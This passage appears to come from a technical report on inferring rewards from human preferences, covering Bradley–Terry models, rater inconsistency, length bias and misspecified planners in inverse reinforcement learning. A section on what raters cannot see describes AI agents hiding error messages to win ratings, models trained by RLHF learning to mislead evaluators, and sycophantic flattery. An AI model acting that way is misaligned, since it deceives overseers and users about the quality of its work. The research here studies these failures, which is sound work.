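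The gap the model infers between two answers depends on how often raters agree, which may have little to do with how much they care. Suppose one pair of answers differs by a spelling mistake and another by a dangerous drug dose. If 95 percent of raters pick the better answer in each pair, the model infers a gap of 2.94 for both. In experiments in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raters were asked directly how much better one answer was than another, and the model predicted their responses poorly. Response times could supply some of the missing information, under the assumptions discussed earlier.

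### Other explanations for the same 70 percent

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's for everyone, and the 30 percent who chose B did so by chance. At least three other explanations fit the data equally well.

Raters may have different tastes. If 70 percent want short answers and always choose A, while 30 percent want detail and always choose B, nobody has made a mistake. A chatbot that always answers like A will disappoint the same 30 percent every time.

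Raters may also have a false belief. Suppose B is better by 0.5, but A contains an invented citation that they take to be real, which adds 1.35 to A's apparent advantage. A again appears better by 0.85.

Or they may simply like long answers. If A is better by 0.35 and its extra length adds 0.5, the total is the same.

To tell differences in taste from random choice, a developer can ask the same raters the same question again. If every rater has a 70 percent chance of choosing A each time, she will repeat her first answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. If tastes are fixed and differ between people, she will always repeat it. *Video2World* (2026), a study of AI systems that build interactive simulations from videos, included one repeated comparison in each rater's list. Raters gave the same answer in 8 of 12 cases. This shows some inconsistency, but 12 cases are far too few to measure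 how much.

### Testing the planner for consistency

Comparison data can show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C. Under the model, each of these reward gaps is about 0.85, and together they put A about 1.69 above C, so the model predicts that 84 percent will prefer A to C.

If only 60 percent do, the measured gap is 0.41. If the model were right, chance would produce a discrepancy this large about once in 2,000 tries with 100 comparisons of each pair, but about once in eight with 20, so the developer couldn't conclude much from 20.

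Using bell-curve noise does not fix the model, since it only moves the prediction from 84 percent to 85. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a more general condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*. If choices come from fixed scores plus independent noise of any one shape, raters must prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C, whichever is higher. Here that is 70 percent. A result of 60 percent counts against all such models, though it still satisfies *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires only that at least half prefer A to C.

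This resembles Afriat's test, because the analyst fixes a planner and looks for choices that no reward could produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model is more demanding, because it restricts both how the options rank and how often people choose each one. Checking those frequencies requires many judgments of the same pairs, which most feedback datasets lack.

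A failure doesn't show that any rater is irrational. Raters who are each consistent would produce the pattern of 70, 70 and 60 percent if 40 percent of them ranked the answers A, B, C, 30 percent ranked them B, C, A, 20 percent A, C, B, and 10 percent C, A, B. Pooled choices can even form a cycle, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows with three raters. If their rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

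The best recent evidence on how often human feedback passes consistency tests comes from images. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers compared designs by four image generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The majority's preferences formed a cycle on 6 to 15 percent of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21 percent expected from random choices. No individual designer's released choices contained a cycle, but the designers kept comparing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed contradictions.

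Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking and do not fall into factions with incompatible tastes. Their test cannot fully support this conclusion. Two factions with exactly opposite rankings would never produce a circle, because the majority would always follow the larger faction. Avoiding circles is also a much easier test to pass than matching the frequencies Bradley–Terry predicts.

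A dataset may pass an ordinary test of transitivity only because it is too small to reveal violations. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore assumes that transitivity fails unless there is enough evidence that it holds. If raters split 70, 70 and 60 percent on three pairs, his test needs about 105 comparisons of each pair to conclude, at the usual 5 percent level, that even weak transitivity holds. So far he has tried it only on simulated choices. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed more sensitive tests for circular preferences and found substantial, previously unrecognized inconsistency in real data.

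A developer who skips these tests will still get a reward, even from inconsistent data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitting procedure finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. With equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit to 70, 70 and 60 percent is about 60, 60 and 70, and the reward gap between A and B is 0.42. If the developer had never asked raters to compare A with C, the gap would be 0.85. The inferred reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer asked for.

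### Separating length from quality

An exclusion restriction can help when raters are biased toward longer answers. The developer assumes that length affects which answer raters choose but not how good the answer is, and then varies length while keeping quality fixed.

In the earlier example, A's true advantage was 0.35 and its extra length added 0.5, for a gap of 0.85. If the developer pads B until it is longer than A by the same amount that A was longer before, the gap becomes 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, and the share preferring A falls from 70 to 46 percent. The average of the two gaps is the true advantage, 0.35, and half the difference between them is the effect of length, 0.5. If the answers were equally long, 59 percent would prefer A.

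Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out almost exactly this experiment in *JudgmentBench*. Practicing lawyers compared legal documents that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of comparisons. The researchers then had the model rewrite the worse documents to be longer than the better ones, and 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons with the new versions. The share preferring the better document fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these shares imply that being longer adds 0.56 to a document's score, while the better document's other advantages add 0.30.

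These figures are imprecise. In their own calculation, which uses percentage points, Yang and colleagues attribute about 66 percent of the better documents' original advantage to length, but the share left for other qualities could be anywhere from 6 to 56 percent. A simple reward per word would also be wrong, because in the original comparisons a larger difference in length did not make lawyers more likely to choose the longer document.

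The exclusion restriction may be false. A longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues, and a model told to write more may add useful points. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges scored answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, but writers whose answers averaged about 520 characters did no better overall than writers who averaged about 230. The judges were rewarding completeness, and the more complete answers to a given question were longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers a way to remove the effect of length but leaves open whether people's true preferences depend on length. If they do, the correction removes part of what people want.

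Evidence from medicine suggests that the preference for longer answers can be harmful. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, and answers that did better in comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that 46 people also rated longer spoken answers more highly, even after an adjustment for audio quality.

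Researchers have also measured how flattery and a confident tone affect human ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analyzed a large set of human comparisons and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertively models wrote and found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive writing.

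The exclusion restriction is easier to defend for tone than for length, because stating a falsehood confidently doesn't make it more useful. But if a chatbot sounds confident only when it is likely to be right, a rater who ignores its tone loses useful evidence about whether the answer is correct.

### What raters cannot see

Raters judge an answer by what they believe about it, and those beliefs can be wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an agent installs software and hides the error messages.

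Suppose a working installation is worth 4 more than a failed one, and raters see only the agent's log. If the log contains an error, they know the installation failed. If the log is clean, they think there is a 90 percent chance that the installation worked. An agent that fails and hides the error then appears better than one that fails openly by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and 97 percent of raters prefer it. A developer who uses the standard model will infer that a clean log is worth 3.6 and train the agent to hide its errors.

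If the developer knows what raters believe, she can correct for it. She can divide 3.6 by 0.9 and assign the result, 4, to installations that work. This correction also assumes that a failure is equally bad whether or not the agent hides it. Without that assumption, a working installation might be worth 3 and a hidden failure 9, because 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 is also 3.6. An agent trained on those rewards would try to fail secretly. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even when the developer knows the raters' beliefs exactly, though in some environments it disappears.

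In practice the developer has to learn those beliefs too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as a proxy for them, but describe the idea as preliminary. A simpler option is to follow Manski and ask raters what they believe. Raters could state the probability that a piece of code works, and the developer could run the code and compare the result with their answers.

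Experiments suggest that the gap between what human evaluators believe and what is true can grow during training. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Ordinary RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percent on reading questions and by 18 percent on programming problems. A model of evaluators' beliefs based on feedback collected before training could therefore be out of date by the end.

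### Judging outcomes or decisions

Even a rater who sees everything may answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Suppose two AI agents update a company's database. One makes a backup first, which takes an hour. The other skips the backup and takes a 10 percent risk of destroying 30 hours of work, but nothing goes wrong.

If raters judge the agents by outcomes, the one that skipped the backup did better by one hour. If an hour is worth 1, 73 percent of raters will prefer it. But skipping the backup saved one hour at an expected loss of three, so if raters judge the decisions instead, that agent did worse by 2 and 88 percent will prefer the other one.

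Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, compared two planners. The standard one adds up the rewards in each clip of behavior that a rater sees. Theirs uses *regret*, which is how far each decision fell short of the best available one. When people compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a simulated delivery map, regret predicted their choices better.

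A developer who assumes the wrong planner will infer the wrong reward. If raters judge decisions and she thinks they judge outcomes, she will infer that making a backup is worth 2 in itself, when in fact it uses up an hour. If the company later installs automatic backups, her agent will keep making its own. This is the same mistake as crediting Ana's bus ride with the reward she gets for reaching the office.

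The difference matters most for agents that take many steps. When raters compare two complete answers to one question, both answers start from the same situation and no further steps follow, so judging the answer usually gives the same result as judging the decision to give it.

### Raters who want different things

Most developers pool the choices of many raters and infer a single reward. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, standard preference learning ranks the answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Under this rule, an answer's score depends on how often it beats the others on average.

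Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so if raters compare every pair equally often, B wins 70 percent of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then gives B the highest reward and predicts that 58 percent of raters will prefer it to A, when only 40 percent do. If the developer removes C from the study, the model gives A the higher reward.

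In this example the model picks an answer that many people like, but it can also contradict a preference that every rater shares. Rawat describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. Ge and colleagues construct a case with six options in which every rater prefers one option to another, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the two in the opposite order. When Rawat simulated such a case with 2,000 comparisons of each pair, the fit made this error in all 30 runs, while a rule based on majority votes that explicitly follows unanimous preferences never made it.

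Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters may disagree. The researchers tested this on real feedback in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Choosing answers cautiously, by the low end of their ranges, made the system less likely to favor harmful answers.

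Learning how preferences differ among raters is harder. If half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, raters split evenly on every pair. They also split evenly if all six possible rankings are equally common. In the first case, B is nobody's least favorite and might be a good compromise, but in the second, a third of raters like it least. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater, and that developers need rankings of three or more answers to do so.

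Some methods estimate how often raters prefer each answer to each of the others, instead of fitting a single reward. They then look for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three raters whose choices formed a cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. These methods don't assume a common scale, but they treat every choice as a true preference, so a false belief or a liking for flattery still affects the result.

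### Learning from clicks

Developers also learn from user behavior, such as clicks, return visits and thumbs-up ratings. This data is cheap to collect and comes from the people who use the product, but it can reflect impulse more than paid raters' judgments do.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a platform that aims to make its users happy but observes only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and both influence whether she keeps using the platform.

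Suppose each video in Ana's feed is worth 1 to her but takes time worth 2. After each video, there is a 90 percent chance that she watches the next one without thinking; otherwise she stops to think and closes the app. She watches 10 videos on average and ends up worse off by 10. With another feed, she would watch one video worth 5 and leave, better off by 3. A platform that maximizes viewing time will choose the first feed.

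Ana might also watch 10 videos that she is glad to have seen, so more viewing isn't always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether increased use makes people happier depends on how the content changed. Viewing time alone doesn't identify the reward, however precisely it is recorded.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that this problem is general. Even when an algorithm can predict behavior, inferring what people want requires a theory of the psychology that produced the behavior. In this report's terms, they want developers to model the planner.

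There is some evidence that the amount of thought behind people's choices affects how biased the algorithms trained on them are. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan and colleagues audited two of Facebook's algorithms in the United States and India. One ranked friends' posts, which people react to fairly automatically, and the other suggested new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. The first algorithm showed people fewer posts by friends from other racial or religious groups, while the audit detected no such bias in the second. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive, but more automatic choices also produced more biased algorithms in a laboratory experiment by the same researchers.

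A developer could respond by giving more weight to deliberate choices, such as subscribing or changing a setting. Doing so treats those choices as a benchmark, which raises the same question of who decides which choices are correct.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

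### Instruments and random variation

Researchers have therefore applied consistency tests, experiments on length and tone, and models of disagreement to real human judgments. Corrections for raters' beliefs are still mostly theoretical. The econometric methods for observational data are at an even earlier stage.

One problem with such data is that users choose their own questions. Suppose programmers like terse answers and mostly ask about code, while students like explanations and mostly ask about history. A reward network may learn that answers about code should be terse, and so favor the wrong answers for a student who asks about code. Economists call this confounding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) varies how closely the type of question depends on what the user wants, to test how much confounding harms reward models. A company can remove the confounding by randomizing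 the type of question paid raters ask, but it can't tell its customers what to ask.

When randomizing isn't possible, economists often look for an *instrumental variable*, something that shifts one factor and can affect the outcome only through that factor. A server fault that cut off a chatbot's answers at arbitrary points, for example, would be unrelated to users' tastes, but it would remove content as well as words, so it couldn't isolate the effect of length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends instruments as a remedy for reward models that favor length, bullet points and confident tone. This proposal depends on finding an instrument that changes one of these features and nothing else that raters care about.

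Economists also use *structural models*, which restrict the reward to a formula with a few unknown numbers. Rawat tried one on simulated feedback about job searches, in which a worker compares possible careers that differ in wages and working conditions. With the correct one-unknown formula, 25 comparisons were enough to find a strategy worth 99.9 percent of the best possible. A neural network needed 5,000 to do as well. A formula that ignored differences in working conditions stayed at about 91 percent no matter how many comparisons it used. Nobody has such a short formula for what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers use neural networks even though they need more data.

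Developers have meanwhile been changing who or what supplies the feedback. Some have AI models compare answers, with or without written principles, and others score answers against lists of criteria. These lists make a developer's judgments explicit, but they can contain the wrong criteria. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers' scores on expert-written criteria favored the better document only 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for direct comparisons. Much of that advantage may come from length, though. The researchers estimate that direct comparisons would have favored the better document only 57 percent of the time if length had been balanced.

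AI judges are not reliably consistent either. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found that changes that preserved a long answer's meaning could still sway the judges' choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, every language model tested violated strong stochastic transitivity on every dataset, by more than random noise could explain. Rawat points out that preferences learned from AI judges no longer trace back to a sample of people. A developer who wants to know what people want would then have to work out both how the judge's choices depend on human preferences and how the reward depends on the judge's choices.

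## Checking what a wrong planner does to the answer

Analysts of shopping receipts, bus trips or ratings of chatbot answers all have to assume some planner, and it will be wrong to some degree. They can learn little from a good fit about how much the error matters, because a softmax planner, for example, can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability. They can learn more by asking which errors in the planner would be harmless and checking which of their conclusions still hold when they change the planner.

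### Which errors a planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea of a harmless error precise. Suppose the analyst assumes the planner p, but Ana's real planner is q. Her true reward R* produces the policy q(R*), and he infers some reward R for which

p(R) = q(R*)

The planner p is *robust* to q if every R he could infer in this way is close enough to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that the two planners differ, that p can produce every policy that q can produce, and that every R inferred using p is close enough to R* when p is the correct planner.

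"Close enough" can mean that R and R* have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies both standards to three planners. The first always picks a best action. The second, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes softmax choices but plans as if it will choose perfectly from then on. The third, *maximum causal entropy*, is the softmax planner used for Ana's bus rides, which accounts for its own later randomness.

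When either softmax planner is correct, the analyst can recover the order of all policies in the environment he observed. The remaining ambiguity comes from reward shaping and from moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The analyst learns less when the optimal planner is correct. If Ana always takes the best of three routes, he can't tell from her choices which is second best.

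Assuming an optimal planner isn't robust to any error about Ana's real planner, by either standard. Assuming Boltzmann rationality still yields the right optimal policies if her real planner gives every action some chance and makes the best action the most likely. But it yields the right order of policies only if the analyst's sole mistake is about how random her choices are. The same limit on the order of policies applies to maximum causal entropy.

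For example, suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ana. She takes the best available route 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks another at random. An analyst who assumes softmax choice will identify the best route, but he will think the other two are equally good because she takes each 10 percent of the time. If the best route closes, he will predict that she takes the other two equally often, even though one is worth 9 to her and the other 0.

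Confusing the two softmax planners can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose Ana picks a street and then a restaurant on it. One street has a single restaurant worth 1.5, and the other has five worth 1 each. Under maximum causal entropy, the second street is worth 1 + ln 5, or about 2.6, so she picks the first only 25 percent of the time. This makes sense if her tastes vary from night to night, since one of the five may be just what she wants. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the lone restaurant is worse than each of the others by 1.1, when on average it is better by 0.5. If he has to book a table for her in advance, he will choose one of the five, which she will like less on average.

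### Tiny errors about patience or the environment

Skalse and Abate's most worrying results concern the discount factor and the transition probabilities. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the analyst is wrong about either input, however slightly, none of the three planners can guarantee a distance below 0.5. (For the discount factor, this requires only that actions sometimes affect what happens next.)

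Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.91. He can add 91 to the reward for every action that leaves her at the office tomorrow, and subtract 100 from every day that begins there. At 0.91 these changes cancel, so the altered reward fits her behavior just as well as the original. At 0.90, tomorrow's loss counts as only 90, so going to the office seems worth an extra 1 each time. If he had used 9,100 and 10,000 instead, it would seem worth an extra 100.

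An error about the environment has the same effect if rewards can depend on the result of an action. Suppose the analyst thinks the bus is late 10 percent of the time. Under that belief, adding 100 to the reward for each punctual trip and subtracting 900 for each late one leaves the average reward unchanged. If the bus is really late 11 percent of the time, the same change lowers the average reward by 10 per trip.

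In both examples, the damage comes from huge rewards that cancel only under the analyst's assumptions. In the first, a correct anchor action rules out these rewards, because they would also subtract 9 from the reward for staying at the office. In the second, the anchor doesn't rule them out, because the analyst can change the rewards for punctual and late trips without changing the reward for staying put. To exclude those changes, he would also have to assume that an action's reward doesn't depend on its result, or at least limit the size of the rewards.

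With a correct anchor, a wrong discount factor still causes some error. In the earlier bus example, Ana's discount factor was 0.5, the ride from home was worth 1 and everything else was worth 0. An analyst who knows that staying put is worth 0, but assumes a discount factor of 0.6, will infer that the ride from home is worth 1.14 and the ride back −0.14. These errors are modest because where she ends up makes little difference to her future rewards. But if someone gives something up for a benefit worth 1,000 next year, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the inferred sacrifice by 10.

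Skalse and Abate also show that a slight error in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. Under softmax choice, Ana saves 50.25 percent of the time if she prefers saving by 0.01 and 49.75 percent of the time if she prefers spending by 0.01, so an analyst could easily mistake one preference for the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. In this example, a mistake would matter little to Ana unless her choices are so erratic that 0.01 on this scale is a lot to her.

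### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure a planner's error by its *KL divergence* from the true planner, which is 0 when the two give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

Their first theorem shows that a slightly wrong planner can still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. If actions are continuous, then for any data and any assumed planner, such an error can come from a real planner that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one and makes every recorded action the most likely one. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward depends on an unknown θ. She makes softmax choices, except that if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval.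 The interval can be so narrow that her overall probabilities barely change. But if the one recorded choice falls inside it, θ is almost certainly below 0.001, and an analyst who assumes ordinary softmax choice will miss this. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the analyst recorded.

Their second theorem rules these cases out by assuming that both planners are *strongly log-concave*. This means that the log of each action's probability, plotted against the reward's unknown parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises then can't become more likely again as it rises further. Under this condition,

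expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

For softmax choice between two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. If the analyst knows that the rewards differ by at most 1, the minimum curvature c is about 0.197. A divergence of 0.01, roughly the gap between choosing something 70 percent of the time and 63 percent, then limits the typical error to about 0.32. If the rewards could differ by as much as 4, c falls to 0.018 and the limit rises to 1.06. So the guarantee is weak when people almost always choose the same way.

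Hong and colleagues' limit on the divergence also weakens for patient people. When the discount factor is wrong, the limit is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), where γ is the true factor and γ′ the assumed one. Mistaking 0.95 for 0.96 gives a limit about 120 times as large as mistaking 0.50 for 0.51.

Hong and colleagues also tested their conclusion on 10 people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers combined the players' behavior into one policy and tried to infer from it where the pad was. As they moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play toward the players' real behavior, the error in the inferred reward fell, and they saw no sign that a small error in the planner caused a large one in the reward.

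Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data, leave log-concavity largely unexamined, and measure error by the numerical distance between rewards, although numerically close rewards can favor very different policies. The first objection explains much of the disagreement. In the landing game, the pad's position was the only unknown, so no huge canceling rewards could fit the data. Hong and colleagues' results offer some reassurance to an analyst who has narrowed the reward down to a few numbers by other means, but not to one who is still choosing among all rewards.

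### Biases that reveal preferences

People's biases can make their preferences easier to infer. A perfect maximizer always picks A over B whether A is better by 1 or by 4, while someone who makes softmax choices picks A 73 percent of the time in the first case and 98 percent in the second. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some environments a biased person's behavior identifies exactly which candidate reward is hers, while a rational person's behavior reveals nothing about it.

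In one simulation, a driver has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two cars in much the same way under all four. If she plans only three steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she swerves off the road to overtake. An observer who knows how far ahead she plans starts by giving the true reward a probability of 25 percent. Watching the far-sighted driver leaves this almost unchanged, but watching the short-sighted one raises it to about 50 percent.

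The observer benefits only if he models the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed softmax choice instead, he often had worse beliefs than if he hadn't watched. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she doesn't see the larger one farther away, and the observer will conclude that the small one is nearly as good as the large one.

Shah and colleagues found that ignoring systematic biases did little harm. Their finding seems to conflict with this one because the two studies used different measures. Shah and colleagues measured how well a machine would do with the inferred reward, and a machine can reach the right square even when the inferred reward values are wrong. Chan and colleagues measured the probability assigned to the true reward, which matters more if the environment will change.

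In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed softmax choice. A developer who suspects that users are short-sighted should therefore probably try a short-sighted planner, even if she can only guess how short-sighted they are.

### Predictions that don't require the reward

Economists often want to predict what people will do after a specific change, which may not require knowing the reward. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calls a prediction identified if every reward that fits the data implies it.

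Suppose a subsidy adds 0.5 to Ana's reward for riding from home. Every reward that fits her behavior is a shaped version of her true one, and it remains one when 0.5 is added to both. All of these rewards therefore imply that she will ride from home 74 percent of the time instead of 67. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that predictions about removing an option are identified too. Predictions about proportional changes generally aren't, because doubling the reward for the ride adds 1 if the ride was worth 1, but 2 if it was worth 2.

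Predicting whether people will be better off is harder. For example, we can work out how Ana would commute in a sunnier city, but not whether she would be happier there.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with American farmland. In an earlier model by Scott, owners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost when they change how they use a field. Scott set some of these costs to zero to identify the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to estimate how much a field in each state is worth to its owner, information that choices alone don't supply. This let them test Scott's assumption, and they rejected it. Both versions of the model still predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted effects in opposite directions when the researchers raised the cost of replanting, as a fertilizer tax would.

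The test depends on resale prices reflecting what fields are worth to their owners. All of these predictions are also identified only for a given planner. In the three-route example, every reward that fits under softmax choice implies the same wrong prediction about closing the best route.

### Bounds

If a prediction isn't identified, the analyst can still report a range. Manski has long urged economists to start with assumptions weak enough to be credible, report every answer that those assumptions and the data allow, and then show how much each stronger assumption narrows the range.

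Ana's past trips alone don't rule out any forecast of how often she will take the bus from home when it loops back to her door. Suppose the analyst assumes that staying at home for a day is worth 0 to her and staying at the office is worth between −1 and 0. Under the rewards that fit her past trips, the ride from home is then worth between 1 and 2, so she will take it between 73 and 88 percent of the time. If staying at the office is worth at least −0.5, the range narrows to between 73 and 82 percent.

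*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to do this for large models. The analyst chooses the assumptions, the change and the outcome of interest, and a computer searches for the highest and lowest values of that outcome across the rewards that fit.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues used it to re-examine a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, who compared three ways of subsidizing exporters. Das and colleagues found that subsidizing export revenue gave the best return and subsidizing the cost of starting to export gave the worst. They assumed, among other things, that firms recover nothing when they stop exporting. Researchers can rarely observe how much firms actually recover. Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirmed the ranking under weaker assumptions, but only if the amount doesn't vary with the firms'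 circumstances. If it can vary, subsidizing the cost of starting might be the best of the three.

### Acting when several rewards fit

Sometimes a decision has to be made while more than one reward still fits the evidence. Suppose two rewards fit all the data a banking app has on Ana. Under one she really wants to save, and under the other she wants to spend the money on her weekend. The app can lock her savings, make her wait a day before spending them, or do nothing.

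| Option | Payoff if she wants to save | Payoff if she wants the weekend | Largest regret | Largest regret if the reversed rewards also fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: lock the savings | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| b: leave her alone | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| c: make her wait a day | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Waiting is not the best option under either reward, but its payoff is never more than 3 below the best. If the two rewards are equally likely, waiting has the highest expected payoff, at 7 compared with 5 for the others. Locking the savings has a higher expected payoff than waiting only if the chance that she wants to save is above 70 percent. With equal chances, finding out which reward is right would raise the expected payoff from 7 to 10, so asking her is worthwhile if she would answer reliably and asking lowers the payoff by less than 3.

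Now suppose the developers won't assume that Ana usually acts in her own interest, so they can't exclude the reversed rewards. Reversing the first reward makes the payoffs −10 for locking the savings, 0 for leaving her alone and −7 for waiting, so waiting has a regret of 7. Waiting still has the lowest maximum regret of the three options, but that maximum has risen from 3 to 7. The app could do better by tossing a coin between locking the savings and leaving her alone, which has an expected regret of 5 under all four rewards, the lowest that the earlier bound allows.

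These comparisons also require a common scale for the rewards. If the first reward were ten times as large, waiting could lose 30, while locking the savings could still lose only 10, so locking them would be the safest option. Softmax choice measures rewards relative to the randomness of a person's choices, so anyone using this method should say how they set the scale.

### Reporting an inferred reward

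An analyst who gives an inferred reward to someone else should state the planner he assumed, the other rewards that fit the behavior, the tests that the planner passed, and the conclusions that would change under a different planner. For Ana's bus rides, he would report assuming softmax choice, a discount factor of 0.5, and the limits above on what staying in each place is worth. Under these assumptions, the ride from home is worth between 1 and 2 to her, and the ride back is worth between −2 and 0. He has no test to report, because softmax choice can fit any pair of trip rates.

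He can then repeat his two forecasts with other planners. She currently rides from home 67 percent of the time.

| Planner | Rides from home with the subsidy | Rides from home if the bus loops back |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice, discount factor 0.5 | 74% | 73–88% |
| Softmax choice, discount factor 0.6 | 74% | 76–93% |
| Softmax choice, up to twice as random after the change | 63–74% | 62–88% |
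| Reversed softmax choice | 59% | 50–73% |

The forecast for the subsidy depends very little on her patience and much more on whether her choices become more random. If they do, she might even ride less than she does now. How that randomness is distributed can matter too. As *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out, an economist's assumption about hidden shocks affects both the estimated reward and the forecast based on it.

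The analyst can also use the table to test the reversed planner. If the company introduces the subsidy and Ana starts riding 74 percent of the time, the analyst can reject that planner, provided Ana is better off when the ride is cheaper.
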